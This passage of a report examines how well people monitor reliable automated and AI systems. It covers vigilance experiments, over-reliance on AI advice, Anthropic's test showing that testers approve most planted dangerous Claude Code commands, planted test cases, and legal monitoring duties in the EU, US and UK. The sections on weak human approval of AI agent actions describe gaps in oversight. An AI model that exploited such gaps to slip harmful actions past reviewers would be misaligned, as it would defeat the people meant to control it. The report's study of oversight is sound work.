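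Loafing of that size wouldn't normally make a second checker useless. If someone working alone catches a share s of failures, two independent people who each catch 25% fewer will together catch 1 − (1 − 0.75s)², which is more than s as long as s is below about 89%. So either people working alone were already catching nearly everything, or the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to show a modest gain.

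Cymek's 2024 experiments gave a more encouraging result. Participants looked for the letter E in 320 noisy images that resembled mammograms, and had to avoid marking the letter F. They moved the mouse over each blurred image to reveal it, and the computer recorded how much they had uncovered. One image in ten contained a target. Some people worked alone, while others believed they were making the first or second inspection in a team.

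The second inspector did not see the first one's marks in the blinded experiment. In the unblinded experiment, the second inspector saw marks that were presented as a partner's but came from a script. The script marked every target correctly for the first three quarters of the session, then missed all nine targets in the last quarter.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
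|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found, out of nine | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Unblinded: targets found in the last quarter, out of nine | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Unblinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Unblinded: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

In both experiments, the pairs detected far more targets than people working alone. In the blinded experiment, pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two independent people who each found 40% would together find about 64%, so there was no sign of loafing. Individually, members of the pairs found slightly more than people working alone, although that difference could be chance. Two independent people with the pair members' detection rates would together find about 73%, close to the actual result.

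Second inspectors, who were shown the earlier marks, spent significantly less time per image than first inspectors. But they did not spend significantly less time than people working alone, so part of the difference may come from first inspectors taking extra care because a colleague would see their work. When the marks stopped being reliable, the second inspectors found about a third of the targets that their supposed partner had missed.

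Second inspectors had loafed much more in an earlier study that gave people several tasks at once. Those who could see a reliable partner's results cut their effort sharply, although the pairs still found more defects than people working alone. Cymek suggests that the lighter workload of a single task may explain the difference. This would fit the 1993 finding that people neglect automation mainly when other work competes for their attention, and it would mean the 2024 results apply better to a quiet reading room than to a busy ward. Workload can't fully explain why the 2018 pairs did no better than one person, since the pairs in the earlier study were also busy but still did better. The 2018 partners monitored at the same time instead of one after the other, which may also matter.

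The pairs may have done better simply because they spent twice as long on each image. The experiments did not include a person who worked alone for twice the time. They also don't show that a second inspection is worth the money, because the pairs raised more false alarms, which a real screening service would have to follow up.

### People supervising AI

AI advice complicates checking because the reviewer sees a plausible answer before forming an opinion. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of the radiologists' assessments were right, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

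Training in AI does not remove the effect. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73%, against 85% for the doctors with error-free advice. Since every doctor had AI advice, the trial can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

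These studies included frequent errors, so they don't measure how doctors respond to an assistant that is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If doctors, like people studied elsewhere, miss more errors when errors are rare and the system has a good record, they would catch an even smaller share of such an assistant's errors.

Requiring people to approve a system's work doesn't ensure that they check it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people tried an AI system that helps researchers review scientific literature and needs the user's approval at several points before it continues. After about 15 minutes, 35% rated their trust in its summaries without further human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who expected to save more time tended to trust it more. These results come only from a questionnaire, in which trust was the lowest-rated of the favourable statements about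 the system.

A much larger test measured how often people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, caught dangerous commands. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each action before it runs. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was looking for. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

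All three effects could have contributed. By the fiftieth request, a tester had spent longer at the screen, seen more harmless commands and gained more reason to think the assistant was reliable. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so people might do better at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it was about to replace these requests with an automated check for most users. Even so, the catch rate in real use would have to be several times higher to provide good protection.

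The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers caught six, or about 5%. If the two kinds of checker had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. In Anthropic's figures, then, the commands that got past the software were also harder than average for people to catch, which is the problem with the 91% calculation.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they are more willing to exercise judgement about the direction of their project than about the eightieth request to run a routine command.

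Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the assistant run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, however, reported that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

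Both descriptions fit the numbers. The rate of interruption nearly doubled, but experienced users still didn't interrupt about 91% of turns. Interruptions are also a weak measure of checking. The largest share, 32%, gave the assistant missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive. The study doesn't show how many harmful actions users failed to stop. Its experienced users are also the ones who kept using the product, and people who distrusted it may have quit.

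The August test makes the change of strategy look more sensible. If approving every command catches only about one dangerous command in seven, a user who stops doing so loses little. No one yet knows whether occasional interruptions catch more. Difficult work is of some concern because a missed error could matter more there. On the service that outside programmers use, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

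### Which remedies work?

Airports have long planted test cases using threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of real luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require it, both to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much. They also warn that some images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. Screeners may become very good at spotting the inserted images without getting better at spotting real weapons.

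Experiments support planted cases less than their popularity suggests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve detection over having two people read each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the tendency to miss rare targets particularly stubborn.

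One difficulty is that making a target common takes many planted cases. A screening service with four cancers in every 1,000 cases would have to add about 107 planted cancers per 1,000 real cases to bring the share up to 10%. Even when 10% of cases contain a target, untrained searchers in the laboratory can miss 40% of targets. Reaching 50% would take nearly 1,000 planted cancers per 1,000 real cases and double the workload.

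Planted cases are more clearly useful for measuring how well reviewers catch faults, because even a small number is enough. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted faults, their catch rate is about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. Evans and colleagues used planted cases this way, and so did Anthropic. The faults should be realistic, and someone must make sure they never reach a patient or a live computer system.

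Planted faults can also make individual feedback possible. When real faults turn up once a year, a manager has almost nothing else to base feedback on. In the 2018 experiments, just expecting individual feedback was enough to remove the loss from sharing the task, which makes it one of the cheapest remedies with good experimental support. But those experiments were short, and the effect could wear off if the feedback never came or had no consequences. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misleading feedback can also help people find rare targets, but an employer who tried that would probably lose the staff's trust when they found out.

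There is a moderate case for blind second checks. They preserve the independence that the 91% figure depends on, and the blinded pairs in Cymek's work showed no loafing. But pairs in the unblinded experiment found nearly as many targets, so hiding the earlier result made no obvious difference to people with a single task. Hiding it probably helps more when the second person is busy and the first is usually right. An AI system's output is especially worth hiding, given how strongly a wrong suggestion affected the radiologists, though this gives up any time the software would have saved on those cases.

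Rotation helps with fading attention. Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests stayed close to their initial performance. But there is no obvious reason for rotation to make rare faults easier to recognise or a reliable machine seem less reliable. A rested reviewer who has seen 5,000 correct outputs will still expect the next one to be correct. Rotating people between tasks may still be worthwhile if it gives each person a period to do nothing but check.

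Sampling can provide the same kind of protected time. A reviewer who spends half an hour examining 20 selected outputs, with no other duties, is more like the 1993 participants who only monitored than those who also flew and managed fuel. This is an inference from several experiments, and direct trials comparing sampling with constant watching would be more convincing. Faults are as rare in a random sample as in the system's output overall. Adding cases that look suspicious makes faults more common in the sample, but the deployer then has to report the random cases separately to get a fair estimate of the system's failure rate.

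The quality of the checks can matter as much as their number, but a manager who looks only at how many checks were completed would not see a difference in quality. If reviewers check a random 2% of outputs and catch every fault they see, they will first detect a fault at about the 50th faulty output. If they catch 70% of the faults they see, the first detection comes at about the 71st. If they do no better than the testers who approved Claude Code's commands, it comes at about the 368th.

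## Who does the checking now, and who is legally required to?

Individual feedback and blind second checks can make reviewers more careful, but only once somebody has the job of reviewing, and it is often unclear who that should be. In 2025, NIST held three workshops with staff from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Rao and colleagues report that participants asked several times who should do the monitoring, and also asked who has to put things right after an incident and "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

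The main candidates for monitoring these systems are the developer, the deployer, the front-line user (such as a doctor or controller who works with the system's output), an outside assessor and a regulator. None can do the whole job alone, partly because the people who can see a fault often can't repair it.

### Five candidates

| | Can see | Can change | Cannot know without help |
|---|---|---|---|
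| Developer | The code, planned updates, and whatever results customers send back | The system itself, often for every customer at once | How each customer's patients, equipment and habits have changed, and what happened after each output |
| Deployer | Its own inputs, outputs and later outcomes | Its settings and workflow, and whether to keep using the system | How a commercial product works inside, and whether other customers have the same problem |
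| Front-line user | The individual case, including things missing from the record | What happens in that case | How often the system is wrong overall, and which cases it missed |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the developer or deployer agrees to show, usually for a limited time | Nothing directly, but it can advise or publish | What it was not shown, and what changed after it left |
| Regulator | Incident reports and company documents from many organisations | Whether a product may stay on the market | Faults that nobody has reported, and daily conditions at any one site |

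Whoever monitors a system can detect a fault much sooner with results from many sites. If a fault spoils 0.1% of outputs, as in the earlier example, a hospital that checks 20 outputs a day will find a faulty one about every 50 days, and may put it down to bad luck. Fifty hospitals that use the same product and check at the same rate will together find about one a day, but only someone who receives the results from all 50 can see the pattern. That would normally be the developer or a regulator.

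A fault at a single site is easier to detect from inside that site. Suppose one of the 50 hospitals changes its laboratory system, and the share of deaths that the tool flags there falls from 60% to 40%. If the hospitals are the same size, the average across all of them falls by only 0.4 percentage points. An analyst at the affected hospital should notice the drop, but a developer watching the average would miss it.

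Developers have the least information about a deployed AI model when they have released it for anyone to download. Participants in the NIST workshops said such models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract.

Deployers can see a system's outcomes and stop using it, but they can rarely inspect its internal workings. NATS could monitor its flight-planning software in operation without learning that the supplier's rewrite had dropped a check. The University of Michigan's committee could switch off Epic's sepsis alert but had to leave any repair to Epic.

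A nurse may notice that a patient looks much worse than the chart suggests, which no analyst could find in the data. But each nurse sees few cases and can't see a warning that never appeared. User feedback is also skewed towards complaints, so it is a poor basis for estimating an error rate. One workshop participant expected people to ignore automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, unless they were unhappy.

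Outside assessors are more independent, but workshop participants said that outside evaluations are often one-off, and asked how to build something lasting. A one-off evaluation is an audit, and its results go out of date. A few AI companies have recently let outside assessors work inside the company, which may help.

Regulators can demand documents and take a product off the market, but they mostly act on what other people tell them. Britain's aviation regulator, for example, did not audit the flight-planning rewrite.

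The deployer is probably the best default for routine monitoring, because it has the outcome data and can stop using the system the same day. It still needs the developer to announce changes and someone to combine results across sites. A small clinic needs more help, since it may have too few cases to measure the system's performance.

### What American hospitals report

In 2024 the American Hospital Association asked hospitals about the predictive AI in their electronic health records, such as tools that estimate the risk of sepsis or of a missed appointment. About 71% of hospitals used some. The survey asked those hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data:

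| | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know | None (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% | 3% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% | 5% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% | 18% | 3% |

The 79% is encouraging, but about a quarter of those hospitals had covered only some or a few of their models.

The "don't know" answers may be more worrying. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. At nearly one in five hospitals with predictive AI, that person did not know whether anyone had checked it after installation. A clinical department may have been checking it, but if so, the results were presumably not reaching the person in charge of the software.

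Coverage also varied between hospitals. Of the hospitals that belonged to a larger system, 62% had evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after installation, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. A hospital group can do some of the work once for all its members. Among for-profit hospitals, 81% reported this level of coverage, compared with 56% of non-profit ones. Many for-profit hospitals belong to a few large chains, so those chains' policies could explain much of that gap.

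Asked who was accountable for evaluating the models, 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group. The most common answer was a committee or task force for predictive AI (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), a committee for clinical decision support in general (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Hospitals named about 2.8 of these five on average, with 13% naming all five and 3% naming none.

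### Layers of defence or no clear owner

Several accountable bodies can share the monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses. Many banks divide the work between the staff who use a model, a separate risk team and internal auditors. In a hospital, a department leader might review the monthly figures, a committee might decide how to respond to bad results, and an executive might make sure the committee meets. Each would notice if the one before had not done their part.

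Alternatively, each body may assume that another is doing the check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single owner of a quarterly check forgets it 20% of the time. If three bodies each do the check independently and forget it at the same rate, all three will forget in the same quarter only 0.8% of the time. But if each relies on the others and skips the check 70% of the time, all three will skip it 34% of the time, which is worse than having one owner.

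Ordinary social loafing would not be enough to cause this. If sharing the work made each body do 25% fewer checks, as in some of the experiments described earlier, each would skip 40%, and all three would skip the same check about 6% of the time. But people in those experiments knew what they were supposed to check, whereas a committee can be accountable for an algorithm without any of its members having been told to inspect it.

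One way to distinguish the two situations is to ask for evidence that someone is responsible for the work. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that teams often assume an organisational chart proves oversight. According to the article, the evidence should instead include a named reviewer, that person's power to decide, what triggers intervention, how problems are escalated, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A hospital with four accountable bodies and all of this evidence probably has layers of defence.

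The hospital survey can't show how many hospitals have such evidence. It asked who was accountable for evaluating models, and those people may not do the work themselves. It also combined evaluation and monitoring in one question, so a hospital that tested a model once after installing it counts the same as one that tests it every month. The survey didn't ask what the checks had found or whether anything had changed as a result.

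The published results also don't compare monitoring at hospitals with one accountable body to monitoring at hospitals with several, which might show whether sharing the duty helps. Only 51% of hospitals responded. The analysts adjusted for differences in size, ownership and location, but hospitals with little monitoring may have been less willing to respond.

### School buses in Austin

When nobody inside an organisation catches a fault, finding it may depend on an outsider who happens to be measuring the right thing. In 2025, for example, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded repeated failures in a system it had neither built nor bought.

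Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, develops its cars' software and operates them in Austin. Drivers there must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out and its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. The district's buses carry cameras that record vehicles that fail to stop. The district had installed them to catch human drivers, but they recorded Waymo's cars as well. Events then unfolded as follows:

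1. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened a preliminary investigation. It was responding to a news report about a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta.
2. In November the Austin district told Waymo that its cameras had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. At least five came after Waymo had said that it was updating the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when buses pick up and drop off children, and Waymo declined.
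3. In December NHTSA asked Waymo for details of the Austin cases, and Waymo recalled the software in just over 3,000 vehicles. A recall of this kind means an official software repair, which Waymo said it had already installed in November.
4. The district's cameras recorded more illegal passes after the recall. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, opened its own investigation.

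The federal investigation began with the Atlanta footage, so the Austin district was not the only outsider involved. The district used its cameras to count the passes, and it kept counting after Waymo announced a repair. Waymo presumably had its own recordings of every pass, but someone or something has to mark a recorded pass as an error before the recording reveals a fault.

A later case, in January 2026, also involved a human mistake. According to the safety board's preliminary account, the car sent a remote worker a query about whether a school bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Retraining the software would not have fully fixed the problem.

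The 19 passes do not give a failure rate, because the district did not report how often Waymo's cars stopped correctly. Nobody reported an injury in the Austin cases, and the cars may well be safer than human drivers in other respects. But the count showed that the problem went beyond the single incident in Atlanta.

Few trusted systems operate where outsiders can record them. When a mortality algorithm misses a patient, there is no footage, and the people who could find the error mostly work inside the hospital. Legal duties to monitor exist mainly to make such organisations look for their own systems' errors.

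### What the law requires

Few of these duties name a particular person, and several are not yet in force.

| | Binding on developers | Binding on deployers | Guidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI | Design the system so that people can oversee it; monitor it after sale | Assign competent overseers; monitor the system; suspend it if it appears to pose a risk | A template for developers' monitoring plans, due by September 2027 |
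| US, medical devices | Report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Report deaths and serious injuries | Advice from accreditors to monitor AI tools |
| US, federal agencies | No direct duty | Monitor "high-impact" AI | |
| UK, health care | Carry out surveillance after sale | Help the developer; manage the risks of health software; keep a list of certain imaging software | Name one person responsible for monitoring imaging AI |

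#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Three of its articles divide up responsibility for monitoring these systems.

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires developers to build systems that people can oversee. As far as is appropriate, developers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, ignore or reverse an output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on automation. The trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone may not do much to prevent over-reliance.

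The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think the system may pose a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use. Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the developer.

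This does not quite require an assigned monitor. The named people have to oversee the system, but the organisation as a whole has the duty to monitor it. A bank could appoint someone to approve individual loan decisions and still have nobody comparing a year of decisions with later defaults. The quality of the monitoring also depends on the developer's instructions, which may barely cover it.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a tool like Penn's, which predicts death within 180 days, because a hospital would delete each score at about the time it could first check whether the prediction was right.

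The European Commission's *Article 72* requires developers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after sale, throughout their lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources. In principle, the developer is therefore the one who can combine results from 50 hospitals. But Article 26 obliges deployers to pass information back only "where relevant", so developers may need contracts to get regular results.

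In 2026, an amending law postponed Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act without changing their wording. The law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July. The two articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates for the high-risk rules as a whole.

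Article 72 is in a part of the Act that was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until the later dates, so developers probably have no enforceable duty under it yet. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan.

One reason for the delay is that companies lacked technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

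The most important exception for trusted systems covers systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111 (published on EUR-Lex), a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The developer can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private company could use an older recruitment tool indefinitely without these duties.

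The exemption therefore applies to the systems with the longest records, which people are most likely to have stopped checking. Drift doesn't end the exemption, because it changes a system's performance but not its design. The exemption avoids the expense of redesigning and reassessing every old product, but the law could still have required deployers to monitor old systems, since monitoring doesn't require a redesign. Medical devices are less of a concern, because separate EU law already requires manufacturers to monitor them after sale.

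The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office powers over some systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. National authorities supervise most other systems. The office can order the company to provide access to a system and explain it, inspect the company's premises, appoint outside experts and impose fines. These powers let a regulator learn much more than it could from incident reports, but only once it decides to investigate.

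#### The United States

US federal duties depend on what a system is for and who uses it. Medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A hospital has ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report serious injuries, normally to the manufacturer, but reporting malfunctions is voluntary.

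These duties begin when someone connects a harmful event with a device, so they lead to reviews of suspected problems rather than routine monitoring. Hardly anyone would file a report if software failed to prompt a conversation about the end of life before a patient died. A 2016 law also excludes some hospital software from the device rules, including certain tools that support a clinician's decision, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for their recommendations.

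The FDA can order manufacturers to study some higher-risk devices after sale. This is closer to routine monitoring, but the FDA has to choose the device first. For hospitals, the main encouragement to monitor AI tools routinely has come from voluntary guidance. In September 2025, the Joint Commission (the main accreditor of American hospitals) and the Coalition for Health AI jointly recommended that hospitals keep monitoring AI tools after installing them.

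Federal agencies have firmer instructions. Rao and colleagues point to M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that requires continuous monitoring of "high-impact" AI. The term roughly means systems whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce this monitoring and other minimum practices, including testing before use and oversight by trained people. They must stop using a system that does not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

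The memorandum puts the duty on the deployer and includes a consequence for neglecting it, which the rules for hospitals mostly lack. But it binds only agencies, and a later administration can replace it without a vote in Congress.

#### The United Kingdom

British rules for health care split the work in a similar way to the EU's. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Its *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* explains that the developer is legally responsible for keeping a device safe, which includes monitoring it after sale. The organisation that adopts the device must help, and must assess the effects of any update. In England and Wales, a health IT standard called DCB0160 makes such monitoring a legal requirement.

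The MHRA warns adopters that the law on liability for harm these technologies cause is unsettled, so they should not assume that the developer will be liable for all of it. It also asks them to take particular care with old systems that their developers no longer support. Only the developer could repair the software, so the adopter may need to check such a system more often, even though its long record would seem to justify checking less.

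DCB0160 also requires a health organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician who oversees the risks of its health IT. The officer may be responsible for dozens of systems, from prescribing software to appointment booking, and can't be expected to know how well each one is currently performing.

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists advises each department to make one person responsible for monitoring and for regularly updating the clinical director. Medical physicists, engineers and IT staff share the work, and local rules should set out who does what.

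The college recommends four steps:

1. List every AI device that the department uses.
2. Decide what to monitor in three areas: whether staff use the AI as intended, whether it processes the right images promptly, and whether it finds what it should.
3. Collect data, for example by comparing the AI's outputs with pathology results and tracking how often radiologists disagree with it.
4. Act on problems, by contacting the supplier, reporting incidents to the MHRA and discussing errors at departmental meetings.

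Part of the first step is legally required. Since October 2024, regulations have required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory must list the company, product, current version, year of original installation and year the current version went into use. MRI and ultrasound do not use ionising radiation, so the requirement does not cover their software, but the college suggests listing other AI devices too.

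A department can use an inventory to see when the record of an earlier version stopped being good evidence, but the inventory doesn't measure anything itself. The college also runs a voluntary national register of AI devices, which a hospital can use to find other hospitals with the same product. If they compare results, they can begin to see faults that would look like chance at any one of them.

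The college's advice to name one person is not law, and a department could follow it badly, such as by giving the title to a radiologist with no time for the work. But it does address the weakness in the American survey answers, because one person has to produce the figures even if several committees share the decisions. The regular update to the clinical director may matter as much as the title, since the director expects the figures and should notice if they stop arriving.

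## How have older industries made checking a reliable system someone's job?

Airlines, banks, medical laboratories and election offices gave people the job of checking reliable systems long before hospitals had AI tools to monitor. Their arrangements differ in who does the checking, how independent that person is, and what happens after a bad result. Some work much better than others.

### The pilot who watches

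An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls. One flies the aircraft, mostly through the autopilot, while the other works the radio, reads out checklists, and watches both the instruments and the pilot flying. The second pilot's job thus includes checking an autopilot that rarely fails and a colleague who rarely makes a serious mistake. The two usually swap roles on the next flight.

For decades, airlines called the pilot who wasn't at the controls the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, wrote in *AC 120-71A*, a guidance document for airlines, that the term "misses the point", because research, accident data and pilots' own experience all showed how much depends on that pilot's monitoring. It preferred "pilot monitoring", reasoning that a title should describe what a pilot does rather than what the pilot isn't doing.

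The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or challenge someone else's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%). In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

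Crews left 11 of 73 procedural errors unchallenged (15%), compared with 28 of 51 errors in tactical decisions (55%). Most of those 28 were failures to act, such as a captain continuing a bad approach instead of breaking it off and trying again. When someone fails to act, there is no obvious moment to object. A first officer, the junior of the two pilots, may also worry that questioning a decision will look like questioning the captain's authority.

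In one of the accidents, at Portland, Oregon, in December 1978, the crew circled while they dealt with a landing-gear problem, and the captain did not work out how long the fuel would last. The first officer did not express his concern in time, and the aircraft ran out of fuel. In most of the other cases, the investigators could not tell from the records whether the monitor had missed an error or had seen it and kept quiet. That gap is serious because better displays might help monitors notice errors but probably would not get them to speak up.

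The 84% comes from a sample of accidents, so it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. The sample excludes flights that landed safely after a first officer caught a mistake. Estimating a failure rate requires observing ordinary flights.

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 normal flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from the airline's procedures, however small. He recorded 899, or about 15 per flight: 391 in monitoring, 194 in the use of checklists and 314 in primary tasks such as setting controls. Someone caught or mentioned only 18% of the deviations, including 35% of those in primary tasks but just 6% of those in monitoring.

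When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the other pilot's deviations and first officers 12.1%. Captains' greater experience could explain some of this gap, but the gap also fits the NTSB's suggestion that junior pilots find it hard to challenge senior ones.

The check that crews skipped most often was on reliable automation. The monitoring pilot is supposed to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off, but this call was late or missing 140 times. The autopilot levelled off correctly anyway, as it nearly always does, so skipping the call did no harm. But if someone had entered the wrong altitude, the call would have been a chance to notice.

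In August 2005, all 121 people on a Helios Airways Boeing 737 died after the pilots missed a wrong setting. Maintenance staff had apparently left the cabin-pressure system on manual, and the pilots overlooked this in their preflight procedures and again in two checklists. They then misread the warning that the cabin was losing pressure, and the aircraft climbed until they passed out.

In some respects, Dismukes and Berman's figures make monitoring look worse than it is. In the half of the flights they examined for consequences, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect, and they estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of the occasions when they could have. Other researchers, who were probably less strict about trivial slips, found that crews caught 36% of errors on normal flights and 63% in a simulator. Each flight also had only one observer, so nobody could test whether a second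 would have recorded the same things. Still, crews caught a smaller share of deviations than the airline industry generally assumed.

AINonline's *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles* (2015) reports that, 12 years after recommending the term "pilot monitoring", the FAA found that airlines' manuals did not always clearly define the roles of the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. The FAA asked airlines to define both roles, and advised the pilot flying to hand over the controls before doing anything distracting. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) added more detailed guidance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot monitoring* (2022) rule legally requires any pilot who sits at the controls of an airliner without flying it to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual.

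The pilot monitoring has little independence, because the two pilots share a cockpit and an employer, and one outranks the other. The monitor's main power is to speak up, although many airlines let either pilot order a go-around and let a first officer take over from a captain who doesn't respond. Neither study can show whether the new title improved anything. Airline accidents have become very rare, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period.

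### Independent challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, which card payments look fraudulent, and how much money to hold against losses. American banks designed their checks of these models largely around the 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

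The guidance's main principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. The regulators thought this required incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer needs some distance from the people who built the model, enough technical skill to criticise it, and enough standing for others to act on the criticism. Banks also need someone with the authority to restrict a model's use.

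The regulators explained why a model's users can't fill this role alone. Users know the business well and often notice odd results. But they rarely challenge a result that benefits them, and they tend to look only at the parts of a model that affect their own targets or pay. For example, a lending team with sales targets will probably complain sooner about a credit model that rejects good customers than about one that accepts bad ones.

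Most large banks divide the work between three lines of defence. Take a model that scores applications for credit cards:

- The business, here the card-lending team, owns the model. Its analysts compare predicted defaults with actual ones, perhaps every month.
- Risk management has specialists who did not build the model. They test it before launch, review it again later, and can demand changes or limit its use.
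- Internal audit checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. Auditors normally report to the bank's board, and they look for evidence such as missing reviews or problems that nobody fixed.

Each line does different work, which should reduce the risk that each relies on another to do the same check. All three work for the bank, so independence here means separate managers and incentives.

#### What applies since April 2026

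On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is looser in several ways, but it keeps effective challenge and ongoing monitoring. It describes monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. Internal auditors still evaluate the process without repeating the validation.

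| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those under the two regulators, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates using statistical, economic or similar theory | Complex methods of that kind, leaving out simple spreadsheet arithmetic, fixed rules, and generative or agentic AI |
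| Review of models in use | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and risks warrant |

The 2011 guidance was never law, though many banks treated it much as if it were. Under the 2026 version, regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had already told small banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

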